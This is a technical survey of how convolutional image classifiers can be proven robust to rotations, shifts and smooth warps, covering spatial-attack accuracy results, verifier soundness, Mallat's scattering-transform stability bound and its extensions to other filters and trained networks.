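# Certifying convolutional perception against rotation, distortion and other geometric transformations

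## What would it mean to prove that a network tolerates rotation and distortion?

A neural network that reads images is geometrically robust if its output stays the same when a small rotation, shift, stretch or other warp alters the picture. This matters wherever a machine that can hurt someone relies on a camera, because cameras are never perfectly level and every lens bends light slightly differently. For example, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, work on networks that detect the runway while an aircraft is landing. If a gust banks the aircraft by two degrees, the picture also rotates by two degrees, and the network must still detect the runway.

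Testing can show that a network usually tolerates rotation and distortion, but proof requires a stronger guarantee. Two groups of researchers have pursued such proofs. Mathematicians working in harmonic analysis prove limits on how much a smooth deformation can change the internal features of a convolutional network, for all images at once. Computer scientists working in formal verification take one trained network and one image, and prove that no transformation in a stated range changes the output.

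### Images, networks and warps

The theory starts with a function x that gives a brightness x(u) at every point u of the plane. The sensor samples this function at points on a grid and records one number per pixel (three for a colour picture, which most methods handle one channel at a time). The stored image contains only these numbers, so it has no brightness values between the grid points.

A convolutional network processes the grid in layers. Each layer slides small filters, arrays of perhaps 3×3 weights, across its input and records the weighted sum at each position. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to every number separately. In the notation of Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, one layer's values follow from the previous layer's by

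$$x_{i+1} = \sigma_i\big(\mathbb{L}_i(x_i)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{L}_i$ is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant, of which convolution is one kind) and $\sigma_i$ is the activation. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the label.

A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so shifting the input by one whole pixel shifts the output by one pixel, except at the edges. Complete networks lose this property. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) attribute the loss to aliasing in the activations and downsampling layers, which turns fine detail into spurious coarse patterns that depend on where the sampling grid falls. Ordinary convolutions have no built-in way to handle rotation.

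A deformation field τ is a map that gives the displacement of each point, so that the warped image is

$$x_\tau(u) = x\big(u - \tau(u)\big).$$

A constant τ is a shift. For a rotation by an angle θ about the centre, the displacement has length 2|u| sin(θ/2), where |u| is the distance from the centre, so it is zero at the centre and largest at the corners. In a 224×224-pixel image, a common input size, a one-degree rotation moves the corners by about 2.8 pixels.

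Software computes a warped picture backwards. For each pixel of the new image it finds the point of the old image that should land there, using the inverse of the transformation. With coordinates measured from the centre, the inverse rotation is

$$R_\theta^{-1}(u_1,u_2) = (u_1\cos\theta + u_2\sin\theta,\; -u_1\sin\theta + u_2\cos\theta).$$

The result rarely coincides with a grid point, so the software has to interpolate, that is, to work out a value from the neighbouring pixels. The standard method is bilinear interpolation. With $p_{k,l}$ for the stored value at grid point (k, l), the value at an in-between point (a, b) is

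$$I(a,b) = \sum_{k,l} p_{k,l}\,\max(0,\,1-|a-k|)\,\max(0,\,1-|b-l|).$$

At most four terms of this sum are nonzero, those of the four surrounding pixels. The pixel at position u in the rotated image is then $I(R_\theta^{-1}(u))$. For example, under a 5° rotation, the inverse map sends the pixel ten places to the right of the centre to (9.96, −0.87). Its new value is therefore about 84% of the old pixel at (10, −1), 12% of the one at (10, 0), 3% of the one at (9, −1) and less than 1% of the one at (9, 0). Points that fall outside the old frame get a padding value, usually black.

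As the angle runs through a range, the value of one such pixel traces what this literature studies as a pixel curve. The curve has no jumps, but it can bend sharply wherever the backward path crosses from one grid cell to the next. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, point out that the untouched image itself sits on such a bend. Move the sampling point sideways from pixel k by a fraction t, and the value changes by

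$$\tfrac{t}{2}\,(p_{k+1}-p_{k-1}) + \tfrac{|t|}{2}\,(p_{k+1}-2p_k+p_{k-1}).$$

The term with |t| has no derivative at t = 0. An argument that starts by replacing a small rotation with its linear approximation can therefore fail at that first step when applied to real resampling code, even if it is correct for a smooth x.

### How often small rotations fool a classifier

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues drew attention to the problem with an early experiment in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017, published at the ICML conference in 2019). They tested standard classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels), CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (large photographs). They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR10, 24 for ImageNet). For every test image they tried 31 angles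 combined with 5 horizontal and 5 vertical shifts, 775 versions in all, and counted the image as correct only if the classifier labelled every version correctly.

| Accuracy (%) | Unmodified | One random transformation | Worst rotation | Worst shift | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 71.0 | 89.8 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 24.7 | 66.2 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 45.0 | 60.4 | 31.4 |

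Thirty degrees is a large rotation for an aircraft on approach. Some of the accuracy loss might also come from picture content rotating out of the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues placed CIFAR10 and ImageNet images on a larger black canvas that kept everything in view, and retrained. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training data helped greatly on the two small collections but hardly at all on ImageNet (32.9%). A stronger method, which trained on the worst of ten random transformations and took a majority vote over transformed copies at test time, reached 98% and 82% on the small collections and 56% on ImageNet.

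Newer and larger models still have this weakness. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a slight camera turn and found that a one-pixel translation significantly changed the representation of about 40% of test images in leading pretrained models such as open-CLIP and DINO-v2. Michaeli and Soudry found that the worst wrap-around shift of up to six pixels cut ImageNet accuracy from 82.0% to 70.9% in one unmodified transformer with convolutional layers and from 70.4% to 50.9% in another. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) compared four vision encoders' features for written characters with those for rotated copies, and found that the similarity fell as the angle grew.

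### Three claims behind the word "robust"

Every figure so far is a success rate measured by applying a finite number of transformations to a finite number of images, so it describes only the cases tried. The ImageNet test used 31 angles 2° apart and shifts 12 pixels apart, and a classifier may fail between them, for example at 5° even if it succeeds at 4° and 6°. This is a real danger, because Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that fooled their classifiers and found scattered, disconnected stretches.

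A stability bound is a theorem. It limits the change in a network's features, or in its output, by the size of the deformation, and typically has the form

$$\|\Phi(x_\tau) - \Phi(x)\| \le C \cdot \mathrm{size}(\tau) \cdot \|x\|,$$

where Φ(x) stands for the features and C for a constant that does not depend on the image. The best-known case is the scattering transform, a convolutional network whose filters are fixed wavelets. Such a bound covers infinitely many images and deformations at once. It contains no mention of labels.

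The third claim, a certificate, is a proof that one network keeps its correct output on one input under every transformation in a stated set. The quantity to watch is the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class c and the next highest score:

$$m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{i \ne c} f_i(x).$$

If $g_x(\theta)$ is the image x rotated by θ, a certificate for the range from −2° to 2° proves that $m(g_x(\theta)) > 0$ for every real number θ in that range. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible and was trained without regard to robustness. They could certify only 1% of test images under camera rotations of 1°.

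One more notion links samples to proofs. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, the smallest L for which

$$|f(a) - f(b)| \le L\,\|a-b\|$$

holds for all a and b. Suppose the margin, as a function of the angle, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.5 per degree. With samples every 2°, no angle is more than 1° from a sample, so the margin cannot fall more than 0.5 below its value at the nearest one. If every sampled margin exceeds 0.5, the whole range is safe. Without a value for L the same samples prove nothing.

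A verifier, a program that searches for certificates, is sound if it never certifies a false property and complete if it settles every case given enough time. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) sets out these two properties for neural networks generally. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a lower limit for the margin over the whole set of transformed images. A positive limit is a certificate, but Batten and colleagues note that a negative one leaves the case undecided. The lack of a certificate for 99% of runway images therefore does not prove that the network fails on all of them. Completeness also depends on the set that the verifier receives. If that set contains extra pictures besides the rotated ones, a complete verifier may correctly report a failure at a picture that no rotation produces.

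For a given network and set of transformations, a sound verifier's certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and the accuracy measured by a grid test like the one above is an upper bound. A wide gap between the bounds may mean that the verifier is weak or that the grid test is a weak attack, and neither bound alone is enough to determine which.

### Why guarantees against pixel noise do not carry over

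Most work on certificates instead assumes that every pixel may change independently by at most some amount ε. The allowed images then form an $\ell_\infty$ ball around the original, called a "pixel ball" here. Verifiers for this case are mature, so an obvious shortcut is to certify a pixel ball large enough to contain all the rotated images.

An image with a sharp edge shows why the shortcut fails. If the left half of a picture is black (0) and the right half is white (1), shifting it sideways by one pixel changes one column by the full range of brightness and leaves almost every other pixel the same. The smallest pixel ball that holds the shifted picture has ε = 1, and that ball contains every possible image, including random noise, a blank page and images of all the other classes.

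Smaller shifts are hardly easier to cover. Under bilinear interpolation, a shift by a fraction t of a pixel changes the edge column by t. Covering a half-pixel shift therefore requires ε = 0.5, and a ball of that radius around any black-and-white picture contains the uniform grey rectangle. A classifier gives that rectangle only one label, so no classifier can be certified at this radius on two black-and-white pictures of different classes. A radius of 8/255, common in the pixel-noise literature, covers shifts of a sharp edge only up to about a thirtieth of a pixel.

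The rotations of one image form a curve, because a single parameter, the angle, determines every pixel's value. A pixel ball around an MNIST digit instead extends in 784 independent directions, and almost all the images in it are ones no camera could record. Durand and colleagues make the same point about changes of viewpoint. They note that a large enough ball may contain the resulting images, but it leaves out the constraints that define the transformation, so the bounds computed over it are too loose to prove anything.

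Training against pixel-ball attacks does not reliably help either. In Engstrom and colleagues' grid test, networks trained this way had higher worst-case accuracy than standard networks on CIFAR10 (6.0% against 2.8%) but lower on MNIST (1.2% against 26.0%).

### What a stability bound needs to become a certificate

Stability bounds, unlike pixel balls, deal with geometric changes to an image. If one of these bounds yielded certificates, a single calculation would provide them for every image, so it is useful to state the conditions under which this would work.

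Suppose a theorem guarantees that a deformation of size s moves the features by at most C·s. In many networks the score of class i is a weighted sum of the features with weight vector $w_i$, plus a constant. The gap between the correct class c and a rival i can then shrink by at most $\|w_c - w_i\| \cdot C \cdot s$, and a certificate follows if

$$\|w_c - w_i\| \cdot C \cdot s < f_c(x) - f_i(x) \quad \text{for every rival } i.$$

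As an invented example, suppose the gap is 2 and the weight difference has length 1.5, so the features can move by up to 1.33. If C is 10, the certificate covers deformations up to size 0.13. If the theorem guarantees only that some finite C exists, as is common in analysis, we can't calculate what size of deformation the certificate covers.

The theorem must also apply to the network in use, with its learned filters and its pixel grid. Even for shifts, a proof about an idealised setting can miss realistic cases. Michaeli and Soudry built a transformer that is nearly invariant to shifts by fractions of a pixel, but their argument assumes pictures that wrap around at the border and an idealised interpolation. Neither assumption holds when a camera turns slightly. Earlier models were built specifically to withstand wrap-around shifts, yet Shifman and Weiss could still fool such a network 11%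 of the time with a realistic shift of one pixel.

Finally, the bound has to be smaller than the margin, and a correct bound can still fail to certify anything. A recent example is Bounja and Sakat's work on small deformations. They use the clean image, the network's gradient and the exact behaviour of bilinear resampling to estimate the smallest score gap between the correct class and a chosen rival over a box of small rotations and shifts. If the error of that estimate is at most ε, an estimate above ε proves that the rival never overtakes the correct class within the box, and doing this for all rivals would give a certificate. They prove that the error shrinks with the square of the transformation's size for a network whose gradient varies smoothly near the image. However, they do not calculate the constant that multiplies the square, and they state that they claim no certification. Without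 that constant, the method certifies none of the 16,384 transformed ImageNet-style pictures in their test. It mispredicted whether the label would change in 10.23% of those cases.

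## How far can a smooth deformation move the features of a convolutional network?

The most complete stability bounds apply to networks with fixed filters, which a designer chooses in advance and no training changes. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, proved the central theorem. Mallat wanted features Φ(x) that stay the same when the picture shifts and that obey a stability bound under small warps. The feature map also had to be nonexpansive, so that it never drives two images further apart than they already were:

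$$\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(y)\| \le \|x - y\|.$$

Here ‖x‖² is the integral of the squared brightness, which this literature calls the energy of the image. Features that ignored all warps would be useless, because a strong enough warp turns a handwritten 1 into a 7, as Bruna and Mallat (2012) point out in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*.

### Why the Fourier transform is too fragile

The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency ω (its direction and number of cycles per unit length), a strength $|\hat{x}(\omega)|$, and a phase that sets where its crests lie. Shifting the image changes only the phases, so the strengths, together called the Fourier modulus, do not change.

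Stretching a patch of fine stripes with frequency ω by a small relative amount ε, so that τ(u) = εu, changes its frequency to (1 − ε)ω, a shift of ε|ω|. Getter and Trapasso (2026) explain in *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* that a less regular warp τ whose gradient has size ε can also shift a component at frequency ω by about ε|ω|.

In the Fourier modulus, the patch appears as a peak whose width depends on the size of the patch, not on how fine the stripes are. If the patch fills the picture, the peak is roughly one cycle per image width across. A 1% stretch moves the peak for stripes of 10 cycles per width by 0.1 cycle, so the old and new peaks nearly coincide. For stripes of 200 cycles, it moves the peak by 2 cycles, so the peaks no longer overlap and the two moduli are about as far apart as those of unrelated pictures. Mallat's estimate for the change is ε|ω|‖x‖, which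 holds until the peaks separate. Since |ω| can be arbitrarily large, no single constant covers all images.

Two other simple remedies also fall short. Blurring the image over a window of width R limits the change under deformation to at most a constant times ‖τ‖/R, but it removes the edges and textures that distinguish objects. Aligning every image to a landmark, such as the point where some filter responds most strongly, keeps this detail. But Bruna and Mallat prove that the distance between two aligned images is at least 1/(2π) times the distance between their Fourier moduli, so alignment is also unstable under deformation.

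### Building the scattering transform

The scattering transform starts with wavelets. A wavelet ψ is a short ripple that dies out after a few oscillations. Shrinking it by factors of two and turning it to a handful of directions r gives a family of filters,

$$\psi_\lambda(u) = 2^{2j}\,\psi(2^j r^{-1}u), \qquad \lambda = 2^j r.$$

The filter $\psi_\lambda$ responds to a band of frequencies whose width and distance from zero are both proportional to $2^j$. This solves the problem with stretching, because a 1% stretch moves every frequency by 1% of its value, which is a small fraction of the band's width for both coarse and fine detail. Mallat also chooses the filters, together with one blurring filter for the lowest frequencies, so that their squared responses add up to 1 at every frequency. The total energy of their outputs then equals the energy of the image.

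The filtered image x ⋆ $\psi_\lambda$ (the star is convolution) still moves when the picture moves. Averaging it over the whole plane would remove this dependence on position, but the average is always zero because the positive and negative parts of a wavelet cancel. Any other linear summary unaffected by shifts is also zero, so the construction needs a nonlinear step.

That step is the modulus, |x ⋆ $\psi_\lambda$|. The wavelets are complex-valued, each a pair of ripples a quarter of a cycle apart. The modulus combines the two responses into the local strength of the ripple, regardless of where its crests lie. The result is a slowly varying envelope with a nonzero average. Bruna and Mallat require an operation that gives the same result whether it is applied before or after any warp. Together with a mild smoothness condition, this forces the operation to act on each point separately. If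 it must also preserve energy and be nonexpansive, the modulus is the only choice, up to a fixed phase factor.

Next, the transform averages each envelope over a window of width $R = 2^J$, using a blurring filter $\phi_R$. The result hardly changes under shifts much smaller than $R$, but the averaging removes all variation of the envelope inside the window.

To recover that variation, the transform treats each envelope as a new image and applies the same wavelets, modulus and averaging again. Suppose two sets of stripes have nearly equal frequencies $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$. Within one band they interfere, and their envelope swells and fades at the difference frequency $|\omega_2 - \omega_1|$. The first average records only the overall strength of the mixture, while a second-layer wavelet tuned to the difference frequency picks up the beat. After m rounds a feature has the form

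$$S_R[\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m]\,x = \big|\cdots\big||x\star\psi_{\lambda_1}|\star\psi_{\lambda_2}\big|\cdots\star\psi_{\lambda_m}\big|\star\phi_R ,$$

and the scattering transform S(x) is the collection of these features over all sequences of filters, including the plain blurred image x ⋆ $\phi_R$. Its activation is the modulus, and unlike most convolutional networks it emits features at every layer.

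Layers beyond the first matter, but only a few are needed. With a window of 32 pixels, Bruna and Mallat found that the blurred image holds 44.6% of the energy of photographs in the Caltech-101 collection, the first layer 45.3%, the second 8.9% and the third 0.6%. With a window of 128 pixels, the blurred image holds none, because they had subtracted the mean brightness, and the three layers hold 73.4%, 22.0% and 3.6%. In one test, distinguishing two textures with the same Fourier spectrum required second-layer features. Bruna and Mallat's classifiers used only two layers and set the state of the art for handwritten digits and textures at the time.

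The transform is nonexpansive because each step is. The wavelet filters preserve distances, and taking the modulus cannot increase them, since ||a| − |b|| ≤ |a − b|. Mallat also proves that ‖S(x)‖ = ‖x‖ for suitable wavelets, so the transform does not achieve stability by shrinking every image towards zero.

### Mallat's bound

The theorem requires that τ has two continuous derivatives and that its gradient satisfies ‖∇τ‖ ≤ 1/2 everywhere (norms of τ and its derivatives are maxima over the plane). Neighbouring points one pixel apart may then move by amounts that differ by at most half a pixel, so the warp cannot fold the picture over itself. Under these conditions there is a constant C, the same for all such images and warps, with

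$$\|S(x_\tau) - S(x)\| \;\le\; C\,K(\tau)\sum_{m=0}^{\infty}\|U_m x\| ,$$

where $U_m x$ is the collection of all envelopes after m rounds, before the final averaging, and $U_0x = x$. The theorem applies to images for which the sum is finite. The deformation cost is

$$K(\tau) = \frac{\|\tau\|}{R} + \|\nabla\tau\|\,\max\!\Big(\log\frac{\|\Delta\tau\|}{\|\nabla\tau\|},\,1\Big) + \|H\tau\| .$$

The displacement ‖τ‖ matters only relative to the width R of the averaging window. A 2-pixel shift adds 2/64 to the bound when the window is 64 pixels wide, and its contribution vanishes as the window grows infinitely wide. The gradient measures local stretching, shearing and turning, and more averaging does not reduce its contribution. The gradient term also has a logarithmic factor that contains ‖Δτ‖, the largest difference between the displacements of any two points. The last term is the size of the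 second derivatives Hτ, which measure how quickly the stretching changes from place to place.

Stretching a 256×256-pixel image by 2% about its centre moves the corners by 3.6 pixels, so with R = 64 the displacement term is 0.06. Opposite corners move 7.2 pixels relative to each other, so the gradient term is 0.02 × ln(7.2/0.02), or about 0.12. The second derivatives are zero inside the frame. If we ignore how τ continues outside it, the terms add up to about 0.18, two thirds of which comes from the gradient term. Halving the stretch halves every term.

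This proportionality is the best possible. Stretching a picture raises its energy because the picture covers more area, and since S preserves energy, the features must change too. Mallat uses this to show that a stretch by ε moves the features by at least ε‖x‖/2. For pictures of limited size, and for R at least ‖τ‖/‖∇τ‖, Mallat also simplifies the deformation term in the bound to ‖∇τ‖ + ‖Hτ‖, with a constant that depends on the size of the picture.

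Each term in the bound's sum over layers is at most ‖x‖, because no layer has more energy than the one before it. If the network stops after M terms, the sum is at most M‖x‖, and the bound becomes C·M·K(τ)·‖x‖ for every image of finite energy. For the infinite network, the sum can diverge. *Energy Propagation in Scattering Convolution Networks Can Be Arbitrarily Slow* (Führ and Getter, 2024) proves that the signals for which it diverges are dense, so every image has others arbitrarily close to it in the energy norm for which the theorem gives no finite bound.

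For camera images this is less alarming than it sounds. Führ and Getter also prove that, for wavelets with strictly limited frequency bands, the sum is finite whenever

$$\int \ln^{2s}(e+|\omega|)\,|\hat{x}(\omega)|^2\,d\omega < \infty \quad\text{for some } s > 1 .$$

This condition requires only that the energy at high frequencies fall off slightly faster than a power of a logarithm. A picture made of smooth regions with sharp outlines meets it easily, because its energy falls off like a power of the frequency. Signals that fail it have fine detail at every scale, including scales too small for any lens to transmit.

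### Why filtering and warping nearly commute

The proof compares two orders of work. One can warp the image and then compute its features, or compute the features first and then warp them as if they were pictures. Writing $S(x)_\tau$ for the warped features, Mallat splits the change into

$$S(x_\tau) - S(x) = \big[S(x_\tau) - S(x)_\tau\big] + \big[S(x)_\tau - S(x)\big].$$

The second bracket is easy to bound. The features are blurred over a window of width R, so moving their points by ‖τ‖ changes them by at most a constant times ‖τ‖/R. This gives the first term of K.

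The first bracket measures how far the two orders disagree, which mathematicians call a commutator. The modulus contributes nothing to it, because it acts on each point separately. Convolution contributes nothing when τ is constant, because shifting and filtering commute exactly. For a general warp, the displacement near a point u is approximately

$$\tau(v) \approx \tau(u) + \nabla\tau(u)\,(v-u).$$

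The constant τ(u) is a shift and drops out. The rest of the deformation displaces the outer parts of a filter of width w by about ‖∇τ‖w relative to its centre. If the gradient is 0.02, this displacement is 0.16 pixels for a filter 8 pixels wide and 1.3 pixels for one 64 pixels wide. Both are 2% of the filter's width, so the filtered results differ by a few per cent at every scale.

The proportions of wavelets help limit the error at each scale, but there are infinitely many scales, and a fixed error at each would add up to infinity. Mallat calls bounding the combined error the main difficulty of the proof. Roughly, the error is smaller for filters much wider than ‖Δτ‖/‖∇τ‖, because the difference in displacement across them cannot exceed ‖Δτ‖. At very fine scales, the gradient is almost constant across a filter, and the remaining error depends on the second derivatives. The logarithm in K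 comes from the number of scales in between.

Each layer of the network creates a new error of this kind, in proportion to the energy that reaches it. Later layers are nonexpansive and cannot magnify the error, so the contributions add, which is why the theorem contains a sum over layers.

The Fourier modulus fails the same test. Mallat rewrites it as wavelet filtering followed by a correction that cancels the phase at one frequency. Applying the correction before a stretch is a different operation from applying it after, and the difference between the two has norm 2, however slight the stretch is.

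### How smooth the deformation must be

Real warps need not have two derivatives. Nicola and Trapasso (2022), in *Stability of the Scattering Transform for Deformations with Minimal Regularity*, looked for the least smoothness that suffices. They used the Hölder scale $C^\gamma$, which fills in the steps between "continuous" and "differentiable once, twice and so on". For γ between 1 and 2, a field τ belongs to $C^\gamma$ if its displacement and gradient are bounded and the gradient satisfies

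$$|\nabla\tau(u)-\nabla\tau(v)| \le A\,|u-v|^{\gamma-1}$$

for some number A. For every γ above 1, Nicola and Trapasso prove Mallat's bound with the smallest such A in place of the second-derivative term.

Below γ = 1 they construct a counterexample in one dimension. It starts with a single smooth signal x and a single smooth displacement τ with gradient at most 1/2, and shrinks both together:

$$x_n(u) = 2^{n/2}x(2^n u), \qquad \tau_n(u) = 2^{-n}\tau(2^n u).$$

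At each step, the displacement and the length over which it varies both halve, so its steepness stays the same. The deformations shrink to zero in any $C^\gamma$ norm with γ < 1, yet the features of the warped and unwarped signals stay a fixed distance apart. A small displacement therefore does not guarantee a small change in the features if it varies steeply enough over a short distance.

The question is open at the threshold itself, where the gradient is bounded but may jump. Nicola and Trapasso come close to an answer for signals with no frequencies above a limit Ω. Assuming an estimate on the sum over layers that is known in one dimension, they prove a bound whose gradient term grows more slowly than any power of Ω.

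Physical effects can be placed on this scale. Ordinary lens distortion is smooth and causes no difficulty. When a camera moves sideways past the corner of a building, the displacement varies smoothly along each wall but changes slope at the corner, which is the unresolved case. Shimmer over hot tarmac moves points by small amounts over short distances and can resemble the counterexample.

The displacement is even less smooth at occlusion edges. Suppose a camera movement shifts a lamppost by 6 pixels and the house behind it by 2. The displacement then jumps by 4 pixels between neighbouring pixels at the post's outline, while Mallat's theorem allows at most half a pixel. Smoothing τ would not make the theorem cover this movement, because a strip of wall comes into view on one side of the post, and a warp can only rearrange brightness already in the first picture.

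### Channels thinner than wavelets are unstable

Other filters, such as Gabor filters, curvelets, shearlets and wave atoms, divide the frequencies into narrower bands than wavelets do, so they separate directions and textures more finely. Replacing wavelets with such filters preserves nonexpansiveness, but it was unclear whether it also preserves deformation stability. In July 2026 Getter and Trapasso settled this question for a broad family of two-dimensional filters.

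They describe the family by two exponents, α and β, with 0 ≤ β ≤ α ≤ 1. A filter centred at frequency $2^j$ covers a roughly rectangular patch of the frequency plane, which they call a channel. The channel is about $2^{\alpha j}$ long in the direction away from zero and about $2^{\beta j}$ wide. The important exponent is β, which sets how fast channels widen as frequency rises. With β = 1, doubling the frequency doubles the width, as for wavelets. With β = 1/2, quadrupling the frequency doubles the width. With β = 0, all channels are equally wide.

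A worked case shows why this matters. Count frequencies in cycles per image width, set all constant factors to 1, and take a patch of vertical stripes with 512 cycles. For wave atoms (α = β = 1/2) the channel that holds the patch is √512 ≈ 23 cycles wide. Now turn the stripes by a small angle of ε radians. Their frequency hardly changes in size but moves sideways by 512ε. At ε = 0.044, or 2.5°, this is 23 cycles, and the patch has crossed into a neighbouring channel. The feature that recorded it drops to zero and a different one lights up. The same calculation gives these values for the other cases:

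| β | Example | Channel width at 32 cycles | Channel width at 512 cycles | Turn that crosses a channel at 32 cycles | Turn that crosses a channel at 512 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gabor filters | 1 | 1 | 1.8° | 0.1° |
| 1/2 | Wave atoms | 5.7 | 23 | 10° | 2.5° |
| 1 | Wavelets | 32 | 512 | 57° | 57° |

In general, the crossing requires a deformation of size $2^{-(1-\beta)j}$. The required size tends to zero as the frequency rises if β is below 1, but it never becomes small for wavelets, where β = 1.

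Getter and Trapasso make this picture rigorous. Their warp is almost a rotation near the patch and fades out smoothly further away, so that all its derivatives shrink at the rate $2^{-(1-\beta)j}$. The first-layer features still move by at least a fixed amount c, for images with ‖x‖ = 1. Making the warp smoother does not prevent this, and neither does adding layers, because every deeper network still contains the first layer. The linear filters alone already fail to commute with the warp by a fixed amount, so the modulus is not the cause. Requiring Mallat's sum over layers to be finite does not help either, because the sum is uniformly bounded across these counterexamples.

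What does help is to restrict the images. The Sobolev norm of order s penalises high frequencies,

$$\|x\|_{H^s}^2 = \int (1+|\omega|^2)^s\,|\hat{x}(\omega)|^2\,d\omega ,$$

and the space $H^s$ contains the images for which it is finite. A larger s means a smoother image. Getter and Trapasso prove that for β < 1, and filters that vary smoothly enough in frequency,

$$\|S(x_\tau) - S(x)\| \le C\,\big(\|\tau\| + \|\nabla\tau\|\big)\,\|x\|_{H^{1-\beta}} .$$

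The striped patch shows that the exponent 1 − β cannot be lowered. The patch's norm in $H^s$ is about $2^{sj}$, and the deformation has size $2^{-(1-\beta)j}$. If s were smaller than 1 − β, the product of the two, and therefore the bound, would tend to zero as j grows, even though the true change is at least c.

This threshold concerns the smoothness of the picture, whereas that of Nicola and Trapasso concerns the smoothness of the warp. The new bound places a weaker condition on warps than Mallat's. The warp's gradient only has to stay below some fixed number less than 1, and it may jump, so the corner of the building is allowed. The condition on pictures is stricter. An ideal sharp outline between a dark and a bright region belongs to $H^s$ only for s below 1/2, so the bound covers such pictures when β is above 1/2 but just fails to cover them for wave atoms. A real lens softens every outline,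 which makes the norm finite, but the norm grows as the focus gets sharper.

At β = 0, the design of the filters does not reduce the smoothness required of the image, because a bound that uses only the image's smoothness needs the same $H^1$. Gabor filters have a compensating advantage, because the energy that reaches deeper layers always decays exponentially, whereas Führ and Getter showed that the decay can be arbitrarily slow for wavelets.

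The instability depends on ever higher frequencies, but a camera can only record frequencies up to a limit. A sensor 1,024 pixels wide records at most 512 cycles per image width, so in the wave-atom example a crossing takes at least about 2.5°. With a sensor 4,096 pixels wide, the minimum falls to about 1.3°. Higher resolution makes such filters more sensitive by a calculable amount, but no finite resolution makes them sensitive to arbitrarily small warps.

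The obstruction does not apply to wavelets, and their stability still depends on Mallat's separate proof. The bound for thinner channels does not reduce to Mallat's bound as β approaches 1, because its proof fails in that limit.

### Must the bound grow with the number of scales?

Mallat notes that max(J, 1) can replace the logarithmic factor in the bound, where R = $2^J$, so this form of the bound gets worse as the network covers more scales. *Random Dyadic Shift Scattering* (Chung, preprint, November 2026) investigates whether such growth is unavoidable. It studies one-dimensional signals and a network similar but not identical to Mallat's.

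Chung's network divides the line into intervals of length 1, then into halves, quarters and so on, for J + 1 scales in total. For each interval, it measures how strongly the signal matches a small wavelet placed there, then assigns that number to two half-size wavelets, with opposite signs. This operation is called a dyadic shift. The network then applies a modulus and a blur, as in the scattering transform. Because the position of the grid of intervals is arbitrary, the network averages its output over random positions.

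Without that averaging, Chung derives a lower bound on the disagreement between warping and shifting that grows like √(J + 1), provided a certain constant is positive. This bound applies to a single fixed grid and warps that stretch the line evenly. Numerical calculation gave positive values of the constant for two standard wavelets at stretches of 5%, 10% and 20%, but there is no general proof. With averaging over grids, and for wavelets with a sufficiently smooth derivative, Chung proves a bound on the change in the features whose constant does not depend on J. This bound is similar to Mallat's and contains the gradient of τ, its second derivative, and the displacement divided by the averaging scale.

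This is because an average over all grid positions treats every location alike, so it can be analysed one frequency at a time. At each frequency only a few scales respond noticeably, and their errors stay within a fixed limit no matter how many scales the network has. A single grid does not separate frequencies in this way, and errors from many scales can accumulate.

Chung also gives an explicit constant, which is rare in this literature, for the simplest wavelet (the Haar wavelet, a step up followed by a step down). Before the final blur, swapping the order of warping and computing features changes the output by at most 10.4·(J + 1)·‖τ′‖·‖x‖, and the factor 10.4 falls towards 6.9 as J increases. With eight scales and a gradient of 5%, the bound is 2.8‖x‖ even with the factor 6.9. This is weaker than the limit of about 1.5‖x‖ that already holds because both outputs are nonnegative and have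 little more energy than the signal. The bound that does not grow with the number of scales has no explicit constant.

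## Do the deformation bounds give usable guarantees for trained networks?

Mallat's theorem covers fixed wavelet filters, but the networks that process camera images learn their filters from data. Training can produce filters with far narrower frequency bands than wavelets have, and these narrow bands cause instability. Any bound for trained networks therefore has to include some measure of the learned weights.

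### Separating the weights from the geometry

*Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* (Bietti and Mairal, 2017) splits each convolutional layer into three steps. The layer collects the patch of values around every point, applies its weights and activation to each patch, and then pools the results by blurring them with a Gaussian of width $\sigma_k$ in layer $k$. The widths typically grow from layer to layer.

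Like the modulus in the scattering transform, the middle step handles every position separately, so it commutes with any warp, whatever the weights are. Collecting patches and blurring do not commute exactly with a warp, but they involve nothing learned. A single calculation therefore covers all networks with the same layout. For n layers whose middle steps are nonexpansive, and a deformation field with ‖∇τ‖ ≤ 1/2, Bietti and Mairal prove

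$$\|\Phi(x_\tau)-\Phi(x)\| \le \Big(C_1(1+n)\,\|\nabla\tau\| + \frac{C_2}{\sigma_n}\,\|\tau\|\Big)\,\|x\| .$$

As in Mallat's theorem, the displacement matters only relative to the width of the last blur. The gradient term grows with the number of layers, and its constant $C_1$ depends on the patch size. For images, $C_1$ grows like κ³ when κ is large, where κ is the largest ratio between a patch's radius and the width of the blur before it. Bietti and Mairal conclude that designers should use the smallest patches available, such as 3×3, and stack as many layers as the desired final blur requires. This adds few layers, because their number grows only with the logarithm of that blur's width.

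In tests of two-layer networks on deformed handwritten digits, the distance between the features of a digit and those of its deformed copy grew almost in proportion to the size of the deformation. Larger patches made the features less stable.

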